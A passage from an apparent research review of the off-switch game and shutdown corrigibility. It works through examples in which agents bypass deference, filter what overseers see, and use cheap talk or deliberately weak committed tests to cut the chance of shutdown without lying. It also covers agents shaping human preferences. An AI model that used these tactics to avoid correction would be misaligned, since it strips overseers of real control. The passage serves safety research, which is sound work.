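A message might also change what the human wants. Neth (2025) notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy, even if it allows them to switch it off, but sets this possibility aside. In the example, if a message turned every −10 into +10, the value of waiting would rise from 6 to 10. The error rate would not reveal this influence, because the human would be choosing correctly by the new preferences.

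### Wrong assumptions about the human's values

The theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities correctly describe what it doesn't know about the human. Carey considers what happens when a programming error makes them wrong. In the version of his example where the agent decides whether to obey, the faulty agent ignores the order to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases the agent is faulty and the risky path is harmful, which does 50 units of damage, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since the human can never get more than 2, the agent isn't worth using whatever they recommend.

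The human's orders can't correct this agent because it doesn't consider that its own reward function might be faulty. Carey adds that, with a small change to the example, a wrong prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) would cause the same failure. If the agent gives a possible human preference a prior probability of zero, no evidence will raise that probability.

Gleave gives a milder example in a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post by Freedman and Gleave. An AI is convinced that somebody loves vanilla ice cream, so when they ask for chocolate, it concludes that they can't admit how plain their tastes are. Gleave connects this with an objection from Yudkowsky and others that an agent that has learned all it can may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. That may be harmless if the agent has learned the person's preferences correctly, but if it hasn't,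 it no longer treats the person's protests as evidence.

Another commenter on the post argues that the agent's model of the human matters more than the human's mistakes, because an agent that knew exactly how the human tends to err could still learn from a mistaken answer. This is a good point about learning, but in the off-switch game the human's answer also decides whether the agent is shut down. Once the agent has deferred, it has to stop even if it correctly interprets the shutdown request as a mistake, so it may prefer not to defer.

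Carey also examines a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues. The agent obeys the human for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey imagines an agent that treats a good act and a bad one as the same act. The human orders the good act every time, so the agent's predictions look perfect, but after the trial it performs the bad one every time. If the good act were shutting down, the agent could ignore shutdown requests indefinitely.

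He therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that would override the rest of the system when a shutdown request arrives. The agent should have no incentive to damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. This would protect a request the human has made, but it wouldn't stop a faulty agent from persuading the human not to make one.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi claims a complete formal solution to the off-switch game. The agent's utility has separate parts for deference, access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task, ranked so that no gain in a lower part can outweigh a loss in a higher one. Truthfulness ranks above the task, so the agent has no incentive to influence the human by lying to protect its task. Whether the truthfulness part also deters a true but selective report depends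 on how the designer defines truthfulness.

### Listening without deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result about the value of information, which Neth traces to I. J. Good's 1967 work. Good showed that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth argues that agents may not meet these assumptions, and that deferring differs from receiving information.

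In Neth's main example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Rob asks and Alice always answers according to her preferences, she approves 90 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε. Asking is worth

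0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

and Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The reason could be a noisy line, a lie, or Alice's failure to admit to herself what she wants.

If ε is 2 per cent, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, since hearing it does him no harm, but he would book the hotel whatever she said. He avoids deferring because it would commit him to her answer. An agent that must obey the human's answer has more to gain from persuasion than one that can ignore it, which has no need to persuade anyone.

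One could reply that an agent shouldn't always defer to people whose answers are unreliable, and Neth agrees that Rob's choice is reasonable if his prior is. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, and getting the prior right may be just as hard. With a strange enough prior, the agent could permanently change the environment, such as through a climate project that turns the sky orange, because it was confident that people would like the result.

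Neth's other objections concern how the agent reasons. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, and a physical system can't be sure that it will reason without error. Neth points out that any doubt about this, however small, makes it rational to refuse information in some situation. This rules out a guarantee for every case, but it doesn't show how often such situations would arise. Misleading answers are the more practical worry, because they can stop even an agent that reasons perfectly from deferring.

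### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

The original game ends after one decision. Freedman and Gleave extend it to 100 rounds with two possible acts, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The agent proposes the bad act in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. In a single-round game, the agent would comply. With 99 rounds left, it treats the request only as information that the first act was bad, so it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other act in the next.

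Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without asking the agent to shut off. A request to shut off then indicates that none of the agent's actions is worth taking, so the agent has no reason to continue. The fix works only if the agent expects the human to use the two answers as intended. If it suspects the human said "shut off" but meant "wait", it has a reason to continue.

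Over many rounds, the agent may ask for approval of a whole plan. People judge long plans less reliably than single acts, so the agent becomes less willing to defer. Freedman and Gleave suggest approving only plans that require the agent to ask again before each small step. A commenter objects that small steps aren't always easy to judge, since nobody could predict the effect of what an agent sends over the internet by looking at the individual bits.

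Asking before every step also takes up the human's time. If each question lowers the payoff by k, waiting in the running example is worth 6 − 10e − k. With an error rate of 0.1, the agent asks if k is less than 3. If it is 95 per cent confident that the act is good and the error rate is 0.02, waiting is worth 9.3 − k and acting is worth 9, so it asks only if k is less than 0.3. Freedman and Gleave accept that an agent should sometimes act without asking, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. But if k includes the time people spend thinking, the agent gains from wording its proposals so that people approve them quickly.

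Freedman and Gleave suggest that deference may fail gracefully, since the agents in their examples usually pause or act cautiously and seldom carry out a rejected proposal. That describes the agent in the 100-round game well, but it is less reassuring when an overconfident agent doesn't ask, because the human gets no chance to reject its proposal.

### Choosing when to oversee

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model oversight as optional for both the agent and the human, with a penalty for each. At each step of a task, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or asks, and the human simultaneously either trusts the agent or oversees it. The human can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

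The agent can't affect the human's choice to oversee at the current step, because they choose simultaneously and exchange no messages. It can affect later choices, because its actions help determine the situation the human faces next and, when both players learn from experience, affect what the human learns.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the human doesn't lose if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation. The conditions are that a single function tracks what either player gains by changing policy, and that the human doesn't benefit from the agent's questions in themselves. The proof holds the human's policy fixed, so it covers an agent that stops asking but not one that makes the human more trusting.

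In one version, both players receive the same reward, which includes a penalty of 50 for an unsafe act and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. In a single dangerous situation, if the agent asks and the human oversees, they avoid the harm and lose 0.2. If the agent plays and the human trusts it, they lose 50. Yet neither can improve on this outcome alone, because overseeing an agent that plays doesn't prevent the harm, and neither does asking a human who trusts. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe policy with minimal oversight exists, and that neither player can reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing by changing policy alone without giving up safety. But a guarantee that learning will settle on some stable pair of policies doesn't ensure that it settles on the safe one.

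In Overman and Bayati's experiments, a simulated agent crossing a grid with lava on its usual route learned to ask the human near the lava, and violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero. They also trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters on scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. The copy playing the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The copy playing the human chose to oversee in 99.8 per cent of risky situations and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

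The game was designed partly with unwarranted trust in mind, where people rely on an agent more than they should. A model trained on a fixed reward may be less prone to this than a person who has watched an agent behave well for months. If the agent could also write to that person between steps, the shared reward would give it a small incentive to discourage oversight wherever it believed the situation was safe. Each success would save 0.1, but if the agent had misjudged the situation, the loss could be 50.

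## Messages between an AI and a human who share a goal

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the proposed act is worth, and the agent knows nothing the human doesn't. An overseer who relies on an agent's reports is rarely in that position. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. The agent can still act alone, switch itself off or defer. Both sides get the same payoff, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for the agent and one for the human, that gives the highest average payoff.

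### The File Deletion Game

A person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent has some code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

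| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the new one. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0.

Suppose the agent always asks before running the code but can't tell the person which kind of code it is. On version 1.0, the person expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from allowing it, so they refuse. On version 2.0, they expect (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so they allow it. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

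Now suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person answers as before, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The agent bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the agent shares their goal.

It does so because the person hears the same question about both kinds of code. Their answers are right for modern code but always wrong for legacy code, which they refuse when it would work and allow when it would fail. Asking about legacy code is therefore worth −0.5 on average, while running it without asking is worth 1.

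### What a question tells the human

A person who knows the agent's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. This inference doesn't change their answer in the File Deletion Game, but in another of the paper's examples, what the human infers from being asked does. The human and the agent each see their own number, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. A human who infers nothing from being asked expects 0.5 from acting whichever number they see, so they always allow it, and the average payoff is 0.5.

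In the best pair of policies, the agent acts alone when it sees a 1 and asks when it sees a 2. Because the agent doesn't always ask, the human can infer its number from the question. A human who sees a 2 then knows that the numbers match and stops the agent, while a human who sees a 1 knows that they differ and allows the act. The average payoff rises to 0.75.

An agent may ask less often when the human knows more. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. On version 1.0, type A is worth 1 and type B is worth −5. On version 1.1, they are worth −2 and 3. On version 2.0, both are worth 3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, they refuse the code on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and allow it on version 2.0. The agent always asks, and the payoff is 1.

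If the person sees the full version number, they also allow the code on version 1.1. This is right for type B, but for type A they now refuse on version 1.0, where the code would help, and allow it on version 1.1, where it does harm. Running type A without asking raises the payoff to 4/3, so the agent does that, and the better-informed person can no longer stop that half of the code.

Giving the agent less information can also make it ask for permission less often. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant that asks a programmer for permission unless it sees many bugs. If it can only tell whether there are more than a few bugs, it asks only when there are few.

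In the extreme case where one side's observations add nothing to what the other side already knows, the better-informed side can make every decision without loss. The original off-switch game is an example.

### Adding a message

Garber and colleagues next let the AI and the human each send the other a message after seeing their own part of the situation and before acting. The messages are cheap talk, which means that sending them doesn't directly change any payoff.

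In the File Deletion Game, the agent needs to send only one bit to reach the highest possible average payoff. It tells the person whether the code is legacy or modern, then asks for permission. The person allows legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and refuses otherwise. The code then runs in every case where it helps and in none where it does harm, so the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Each kind of code is good on one version and bad on the other, so if the person sends no message, the agent must always ask to achieve this payoff. The agent's message therefore restores full deference.

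This message influences the overseer's decision without changing how often they stop the agent. An agent that always asks is refused half the time either way. With the message, some of those refusals block legacy code that would have failed instead of legacy code that would have worked. A test that measured only the probability of a shutdown request would detect no influence, although the message doubles the payoff from 1 to 2.

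The person can trust the message because the agent would be worse off if it lied. If it called legacy code modern, the person would give the wrong answer, and both would get a lower payoff. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports a similar result for messages from the human to the AI. It treats the human's preferences as private information and shows that the human has no incentive to lie to the AI.

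A shared goal doesn't guarantee that the message will work, though. If the person ignores it, they answer according to their version alone, and the agent does best to go back to running legacy code unasked. As long as the agent does this, the person loses nothing by ignoring its messages. Neither side can do better by changing only its own policy, so they could stay at an average payoff of 7/4 indefinitely. If the person listens but swaps the meanings of "legacy" and "modern", the average payoff is (−1 − 5)/4 = −1.5, which is worse than never running any code. That mistake is unlikely with plain words but easy to make with an unexplained status code.

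Whether the agent defers also depends on who sends the messages. If the person tells the agent which version they have, the agent knows everything relevant and can reach the payoff of 2 without asking permission. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, there is a best pair of policies in which the agent always defers if it can report everything it has seen, and one in which it never defers if the human can report everything. An overseer who wants to keep the power to stop the agent therefore has more reason to ask for its reports than to brief it thoroughly.

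### How one more message can end deference

Giving the AI and the human more messages never lowers their best average payoff, since they can ignore the extra ones. But it can make the AI defer less often, and Garber and colleagues construct a game in which one extra message almost eliminates deference.

In the example below, the agent sees one of three situations. Situations 1 and 2 are rare, with a probability of 1 per cent each, and situation 3 has the remaining 98 per cent. The human sees one of four equally likely signals. Payoffs are much larger in the rare situations, where a mistake loses 1,000, than in the common one, where it loses about 1. The table shows each payoff multiplied by the probability of its situation. A plan's average payoff is the sum of the entries for the cases in which the agent acts, divided by four.

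| Human's signal | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Second | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Third | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent can't send an informative message, it does best to ask every time. The human then allows the act only on the fourth signal, and the average payoff is 30/4 = 7.5. If the agent instead acted alone in situation 3, it would get 9.5 there and 20 from the rare situations, for a lower average of 7.375.

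If the agent can choose between two messages, its best plan is to ask only in the rare situations and use the message to tell the human which one it is in. The human can then allow the act on two of the four signals in each rare situation, which contributes 15 each time. The agent acts alone in situation 3, which contributes 9.5, so the average is 39.5/4 = 9.875. If it always asked, it would have to use the same message for two situations, and its best average would be 39/4 = 9.75.

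The agent therefore goes from always asking to asking 2 per cent of the time. Making the rare situations rarer brings that share arbitrarily close to zero. With a third message, the agent can always tell the human which situation it is in. It then goes back to always asking, and the average payoff rises to 10.375.

The table differs in one entry from the one Garber and colleagues published, which has 1 instead of 1.5. With their value, the two plans tie at 9.75, so an agent with two messages could always ask without loss, and their list of alternatives leaves out this plan. Any value between 1 and 2 breaks the tie and gives the result they claim, so the slip doesn't affect their conclusion.

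The agent in this game decides alone when little is at stake and consults the human when a mistake would be very harmful. Many overseers would be happy with that arrangement. The example is evidence that an overseer can't judge a new reporting channel by how often the agent asks. It is weaker evidence that messages are dangerous. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such games are common in practice. They also show that taking messages away from the human can make the agent ask less often.

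Designers who want the agent to ask even when asking lowers the shared payoff would have to make it value deference separately from that payoff. Nayebi does this in an adapted version of the same game by ranking deference above the task. In the File Deletion Game without messages, an agent with that ranking should also ask about legacy code, which lowers the average payoff from 7/4 to 1.

### A human who ignores what the agent's behaviour reveals

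The best pairs of policies require the human to know the agent's policy and draw the right conclusions from it. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides as if the agent's behaviour revealed nothing, allowing the act if it looks good based on their own information and stopping it if it looks bad. Experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate in advance reason only a step or two about what others will do. Finding the best pair of policies is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

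Giving this human more information can lower the payoff. In the paper's example, the human's part of the situation is 1, 2 or 3 and the agent's part is A or B, with all six combinations equally likely. Acting is worth 1 when the human's part is 1 and −4 when it is 3, whatever the agent's part is. When the human's part is 2, acting is worth 2 with A and −3 with B.

A human who sees the number expects a payoff from the act of 1 in situation 1, −0.5 in situation 2 and −4 in situation 3, so they allow it only in situation 1. The agent always asks, and the average payoff is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

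Now suppose the human can tell only whether the number is 3. If it isn't, acting is worth (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 0.25 on average, so they allow it. The agent asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, for an average payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. An agent that could choose what to show this human would hide whether the number is 1 or 2, for the human's own benefit.

Hiding the information also reduces shutdown requests. The better-informed human stops the agent in four of the six cases, but the less-informed human stops it in only one, because the agent switches itself off in three others. The human now depends on the agent to do so. If a fault made the agent ask the human in every case, the less-informed human would get an average payoff of 1/6, half of what they would get with full information.

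A fully informed human would also get 1/2 if they understood that the agent asks only when it sees A, because they would then allow the act in situation 2. If the agent always asked and reported whether it had seen A or B, and the human used the report, the payoff would be (1 + 1 + 2)/6 = 2/3. The agent has a reason to conceal information only because the human in this example learns nothing from its actions or reports.

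### Observation interference

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study such concealment more generally in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. The human and the AI assistant again share a payoff, and each may see only part of the world. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effects and payoff but give the human more information.

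An assistant never needs to interfere if the human knows everything it knows. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. The human then chooses whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment's expected payoff is −0.5, so the human would decline and get 0. The assistant turns logging on, which reveals any errors and raises the average payoff from 0 to 0.5. Unlike an agent under causal indifference, it has a reason to report its own failures.

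An assistant with private information may have to interfere even if the human is fully rational. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant can see which versions will work with the rest of the human's system, and it can't send the human a message. The best it can do is delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that the human chooses one that works.

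The deletion by itself removes information, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by a single action from interference by a whole policy, and they prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without policy-level interference. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. An overseer who doesn't know the policy may mistake a filtered list for a complete one.

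Letting the assistant send unlimited free messages also removes the need for interference, since it can tell the human which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this is enough in practice, because reading takes time and effort and the assistant and the human may misunderstand each other.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, someone chooses between two computers on a shared cluster, both built for ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look like a machine built for graphics processing, so that the choice reveals which kind the person prefers. It can use this later when it chooses on their behalf. The person could instead reveal the preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first machine if they prefer graphics processing, but people normally just choose the machine they like better. If the assistant and the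 person can message each other freely, the assistant doesn't need the false description.

Human error gives the assistant another reason to leave out information. Suppose a person chooses between two settings for a command. The better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the other is worth nothing. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its reader expects the better one to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues use a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, as in the original off-switch game. At one level of error, this human gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they make more mistakes after reading that the better setting is worth only 1.

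They also simulated a game in which a human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers. The human sees one number for every product, and the assistant sees the other number for some products. The assistant can hide the human's number for any product, which rules that product out. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products so that only one choice was left. With a more rational human, it had to weigh the information that hiding would convey against the information it would destroy. It had more reason to hide products when it had more private information, and no reason when it had none.

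An agent that has little confidence in its overseer's judgment can effectively make the decision itself by choosing what to include in its reports, without disabling the switch or lying. An overseer who chooses nearly at random would still have the formal power to decide, and a log would show that the agent deferred every time.

### What the assumptions contribute

These results depend on several idealised assumptions, most of which Garber and colleagues list as open questions. The human can trust the agent's messages because the two share a payoff, and loses that assurance once their payoffs diverge. But even a shared payoff may not include everything the human cares about. Suppose the human in the File Deletion Game dislikes having code run without their permission, and each time is as bad for them as losing u units of payoff. The plan that bypasses them is then worth 7/4 − u/2. If u is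 more than 1.5, always asking is better even without messages. An agent that maximises only the payoffs in the table would still bypass them.

The games also assume that asking for human feedback doesn't lower the payoff, although *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* showed how much the original off-switch result depends on this assumption. Suppose the agent can say which kind of code it has, but each question lowers the payoff by k. Asking about legacy code improves the outcome by 0.5 on average, so the agent stops asking about it once k exceeds 0.5. It keeps asking about modern code until k reaches 2.5, because the person's refusals prevent crashes.

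The File Deletion Game lasts for one round. If the same person made many requests, the agent would learn their version the first time they answered a question about modern code. It would then know everything they know, so it could make every later decision alone without any loss. If asking questions reduced its payoff, the agent would do better never to ask again.

The assumption of coordinated play may be the hardest to meet. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, compares the best joint policies with those of a human who considers only the current round. Only the human knows their own values, and only the AI knows the quality of the act it proposes. In some cases, the AI knows that the act is harmful and that shutdown would help, but the human relies on their prior beliefs and doesn't step in. Tong attributes this avoidable harm to a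 lack of credible communication, even though the human and AI share a goal. Over repeated rounds, the human can learn from outcomes and the AI can signal through its behaviour, but the human's oversight responds one round late.

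## Influence by words alone when goals differ

The overseer in the File Deletion Game can trust the agent's message because a lie would hurt them both. The overseer has no such reason to trust an agent that gains from continuing to run whatever the facts are. By the basic calculation, this agent gains d × (R − S) when it lowers the probability of a button press by d. Its incentive depends on R and S, which are the same whether it cuts a wire or writes a report. Its power is the largest d it can achieve, which depends heavily on the method it uses.

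The economist Kamenica (2019) distinguishes three ways to influence what people do. You can change their incentives, for example with payments or threats, change how easy it is for them to achieve something, or give them information, which he calls persuasion. Blackmail changes the overseer's incentives, a disabled button changes what the overseer can do, and influence by words alone is persuasion.

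An agent that disables the button can bring the probability of a press to zero whatever the overseer believes. A message works only by changing the overseer's beliefs. If the overseer is rational, the beliefs that the possible messages produce, weighted by how often each message arrives, must average out to the belief the overseer started with. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calls this constraint Bayes plausibility. If hearing "all is well" makes the overseer less worried, then not hearing it must make them more worried. The agent can therefore choose how to spread this overseer's worry across its messages, but it can't reduce the average.

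### Shutdown models with part of the problem

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds messages to the off-switch game, but the human sends them. The human reports some preferences, and the robot learns from them before it acts, defers or does nothing.

Overman and Bayati let the agent and the human have different rewards. In a strict version of their game, the human can correct the agent only by switching it off, and the agent can consult the human only by asking. An agent that values staying on is therefore worse off asking whenever the human might intervene.

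Other models have an AI with its own goal and free use of messages, but no shutdown decision. Economists have standard models of communication between people whose interests differ, developed for sellers, expert advisers and prosecutors. The examples below apply these models to shutdown as illustrations and are not published results.

The examples all use the same numbers. The agent is harmful with probability 0.3, and only the agent knows whether it is. The overseer gets 1 if a safe agent runs, −3 if a harmful agent runs, and 0 if they stop it. The agent gets 1 if it runs and 0 if the overseer stops it. Without a message from the agent, the overseer expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 from letting it run, so they stop it. They would let it run if they thought the chance of harm was 0.25 or less.

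### Messages that prove nothing

In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, an informed sender can send any message, true or false. Suppose the agent can report "fine" or "stop me". If "fine" made the overseer more willing to let it run, the agent would report "fine" whether or not it was harmful. The report would then carry no information, so the chance of harm would still be 0.3 and the overseer would press the shutdown button.

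No set of messages helps. The agent only sends messages that give it the best available chance of running, so if any of them can persuade the overseer, all of them must. Each would then have to leave the overseer's estimate of the chance of harm at 0.25 or below, which is impossible because those estimates must average 0.3. The agent therefore has no power to influence the overseer with messages, although its incentive to do so hasn't changed. It would still gain from cutting the wire, and has more reason to consider it now that messages don't work.

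The sceptical overseer stops the agent even in the 70 per cent of cases where it is safe, because a safe agent cannot show that it is safe. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists things that can make cheap talk credible, including a reliable history, a longer conversation and repeated dealings.

An openly biased agent can also be informative about matters on which it has no bias. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, found that an expert with well-known motives can credibly compare one dimension of a problem with another. Suppose the agent has two plans, A and B, and exactly one is harmful, with equal odds. Running either without knowing which is harmful has an expected value of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 to the overseer, so the overseer presses. If the agent wants to run but doesn't care which plan, it has no reason to lie about which one is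 safe, so the overseer can believe it. The probability of a press then falls from 1 to 0, and both gain.

Now let the agent get 2 from running plan A and 1 from plan B. If the overseer believed every report, the agent would always recommend A. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, observe that such a sender gains credibility by making the reports that favor it less informative. Suppose the agent recommends A whenever A is safe, and also in a third of the cases where B is safe. After hearing "A", the overseer thinks A is harmful with probability 0.25, so running it and stopping are equally good for the overseer. If the overseer runs it half the time, recommending A is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the agent, the same as recommending B, so the agent has no reason to change its reports. The overseer stops the agent a third of the time and gets 1/3 on average.

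*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Diehl and Kuzmics, 2023) shows that in a class of games studied by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, no informative outcome survives even slight uncertainty about what the sender wants. An overseer will seldom know exactly how much an agent prefers one plan to another. The paper also finds that in games with two possible states, the best payoff in Lipnowski and Ravid's analysis survives if the sender's preferences depend slightly on the facts.

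Uncertainty about the agent's goals can also increase its power. Go back to the single plan, and suppose the overseer thinks there is a probability a that the agent always reports the truth, and otherwise that it always reports "fine". The chance of harm after "fine" is

0.3 × (1 − a) / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − a)),

which is 0.25 or less once a reaches 2/9. An overseer who thinks there is a 22 per cent chance that the agent is honest will therefore accept "fine" every time. If a is 0.5 and that estimate is right, the overseer gets 0.25 on average. If the agent is in fact one of the dishonest ones, it always runs, and they get −0.2.

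An agent that never reported bad news would reveal its dishonesty over many reports. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned, and its misaligned AI sends each message as often as an aligned one would. Similarly, if an honest agent would ask to be stopped in 30 per cent of cases, a misaligned agent could ask equally often but choose the cases where stopping loses it least. The overseer would then press the shutdown button as often as with an honest agent, but in the wrong runs.

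### Evidence the agent can withhold but not fake

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published models in 1981 in which a seller can withhold information about quality but can't lie about it. Suppose an agent can likewise withhold its audit score but can't misreport it. The score is 20, 40, 60 or 80, with equal odds, and the overseer grants the agent as many hours of unsupervised running as it expects the score to be. If no agent showed its score, the overseer would grant each one 50 hours, so agents with 60 or 80 would do better to show theirs. The overseer would then expect a silent agent to have 20 or 40 and grant it 30 hours, so the agent with 40 would show its score too. Only the agent with 20 gains nothing by showing its score, and the overseer can infer that score from its silence.

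In the shutdown example, suppose the agent has a log that proves whether it is safe. A safe agent shows the log and runs. A harmful agent withholds it, and the overseer presses the shutdown button. Overall, the probability of a press is 0.3 and the overseer's expected payoff is 0.7, the most they could get if they knew everything the agent knows.

This result depends on what the overseer does by default. If the chance of harm were 0.2 instead of 0.3, letting the agent run without any information would be worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the overseer would let it run by default. A safe agent might then not show its log, and a missing log would no longer be grounds for suspicion. The overseer would get 0.2, but could get 0.8 by committing to stop any agent that doesn't show its log. An overseer who is inclined to trust the agent therefore needs this commitment more than one who is inclined to stop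 it.

The overseer must also know that the evidence exists. In the original example, suppose half of all agents have no log, and nobody can check which ones. The overseer hears nothing from harmful agents with a log or from any agent without one, and 46 per cent of these silent agents are harmful. The overseer therefore presses the shutdown button for all the silent agents, and the overseer's average payoff is 0.35 instead of 0.7. An agent that can prevent the log from being written benefits from this ambiguity only if the overseer's default is to let it run.

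### A reporting policy that binds the agent

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender chooses in advance what information to produce and must report the result in full. Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and wants to reach the right verdict. The judge acquits if she has no evidence, and convicts 30 per cent of the time if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

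The agent can do the same. It commits to reporting "fine" whenever it is safe, and also with probability x when it is harmful. After "fine", the chance of harm is 0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x). This stays at 0.25 or below as long as x is at most 7/9. With x at 7/9, the agent reports "fine" with probability

0.7 + 0.3 × 7/9 = 0.933,

and the overseer lets it run each time. The probability of a press falls from 1 to about 0.07. The overseer's average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.233 × 3 = 0, the same as if they had never listened. Full disclosure would have given them 0.7, so the agent's choice of policy takes the whole benefit of communication.

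When x is exactly 7/9, the overseer is indifferent after hearing "fine", and the example assumes that they let the agent run. An agent that didn't want to rely on this assumption could lower x to 0.75, which gives the overseer an expected payoff of 0.025 and raises the probability of a press to 0.075.

A more cautious overseer would press more often without gaining much. If they lost 9 from harm instead of 3, they would let the agent run only when the chance of harm was 0.1 or less. The agent would have to admit to being harmful far more often, which would raise the probability of a press to 0.22. But the overseer's average payoff would still be 0, because the agent would again choose the policy that only just persuades them to let it run.

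The agent never has to make a false statement to influence the overseer. It could choose a safety test that passes every safe agent and catches only two in nine harmful ones, have the results sent straight to the overseer, and describe the test accurately. The overseer would know how weak the test was and would still let the agent run after a pass.

The plan fails without the commitment, because an agent that finds out it is harmful is supposed to report this two times in nine but would rather report "fine". *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) compares the two cases on a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. Cheap talk can at best fill in the dips in that curve, while a committed sender can connect points on it with straight lines. In the shutdown example, the payoff is 1 until the chance of harm passes 0.25 and 0 after that, so the curve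 has no dips and cheap talk gains the agent nothing. With commitment, the agent's payoff at a 0.3 chance of harm is 0.933, the height of the straight line from the corner at 0.25 to certain harm.

Commitment can also work in the overseer's favour. If the overseer first announces that they will press unless the test catches every harmful case, the agent does best to accept that test, since running 70 per cent of the time beats never running. The overseer then gets 0.7. The outcome therefore depends on who chooses the tests.

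*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks these forms of communication from least to most trustworthy as cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion. The ranking is a reasonable measure of how far the overseer can rely on each channel, but a misleading guide to how much the overseer benefits, because in the shutdown example disclosure gives the overseer 0.7 and persuasion gives them nothing.

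Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a human can gain from a misaligned AI that persuades in this way. The human guesses a string of bits, for example whether each of several subtasks is finished, and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI knows the string and wants the human to guess 1 as often as possible. If the bits are independent, the human scores no more on average than by ignoring the AI, just as in the shutdown example. If the bits are related, the human can gain, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that the average score is at most 1.5 times what the human would get by ignoring the AI. The best example they construct has six bits and raises the score by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26.

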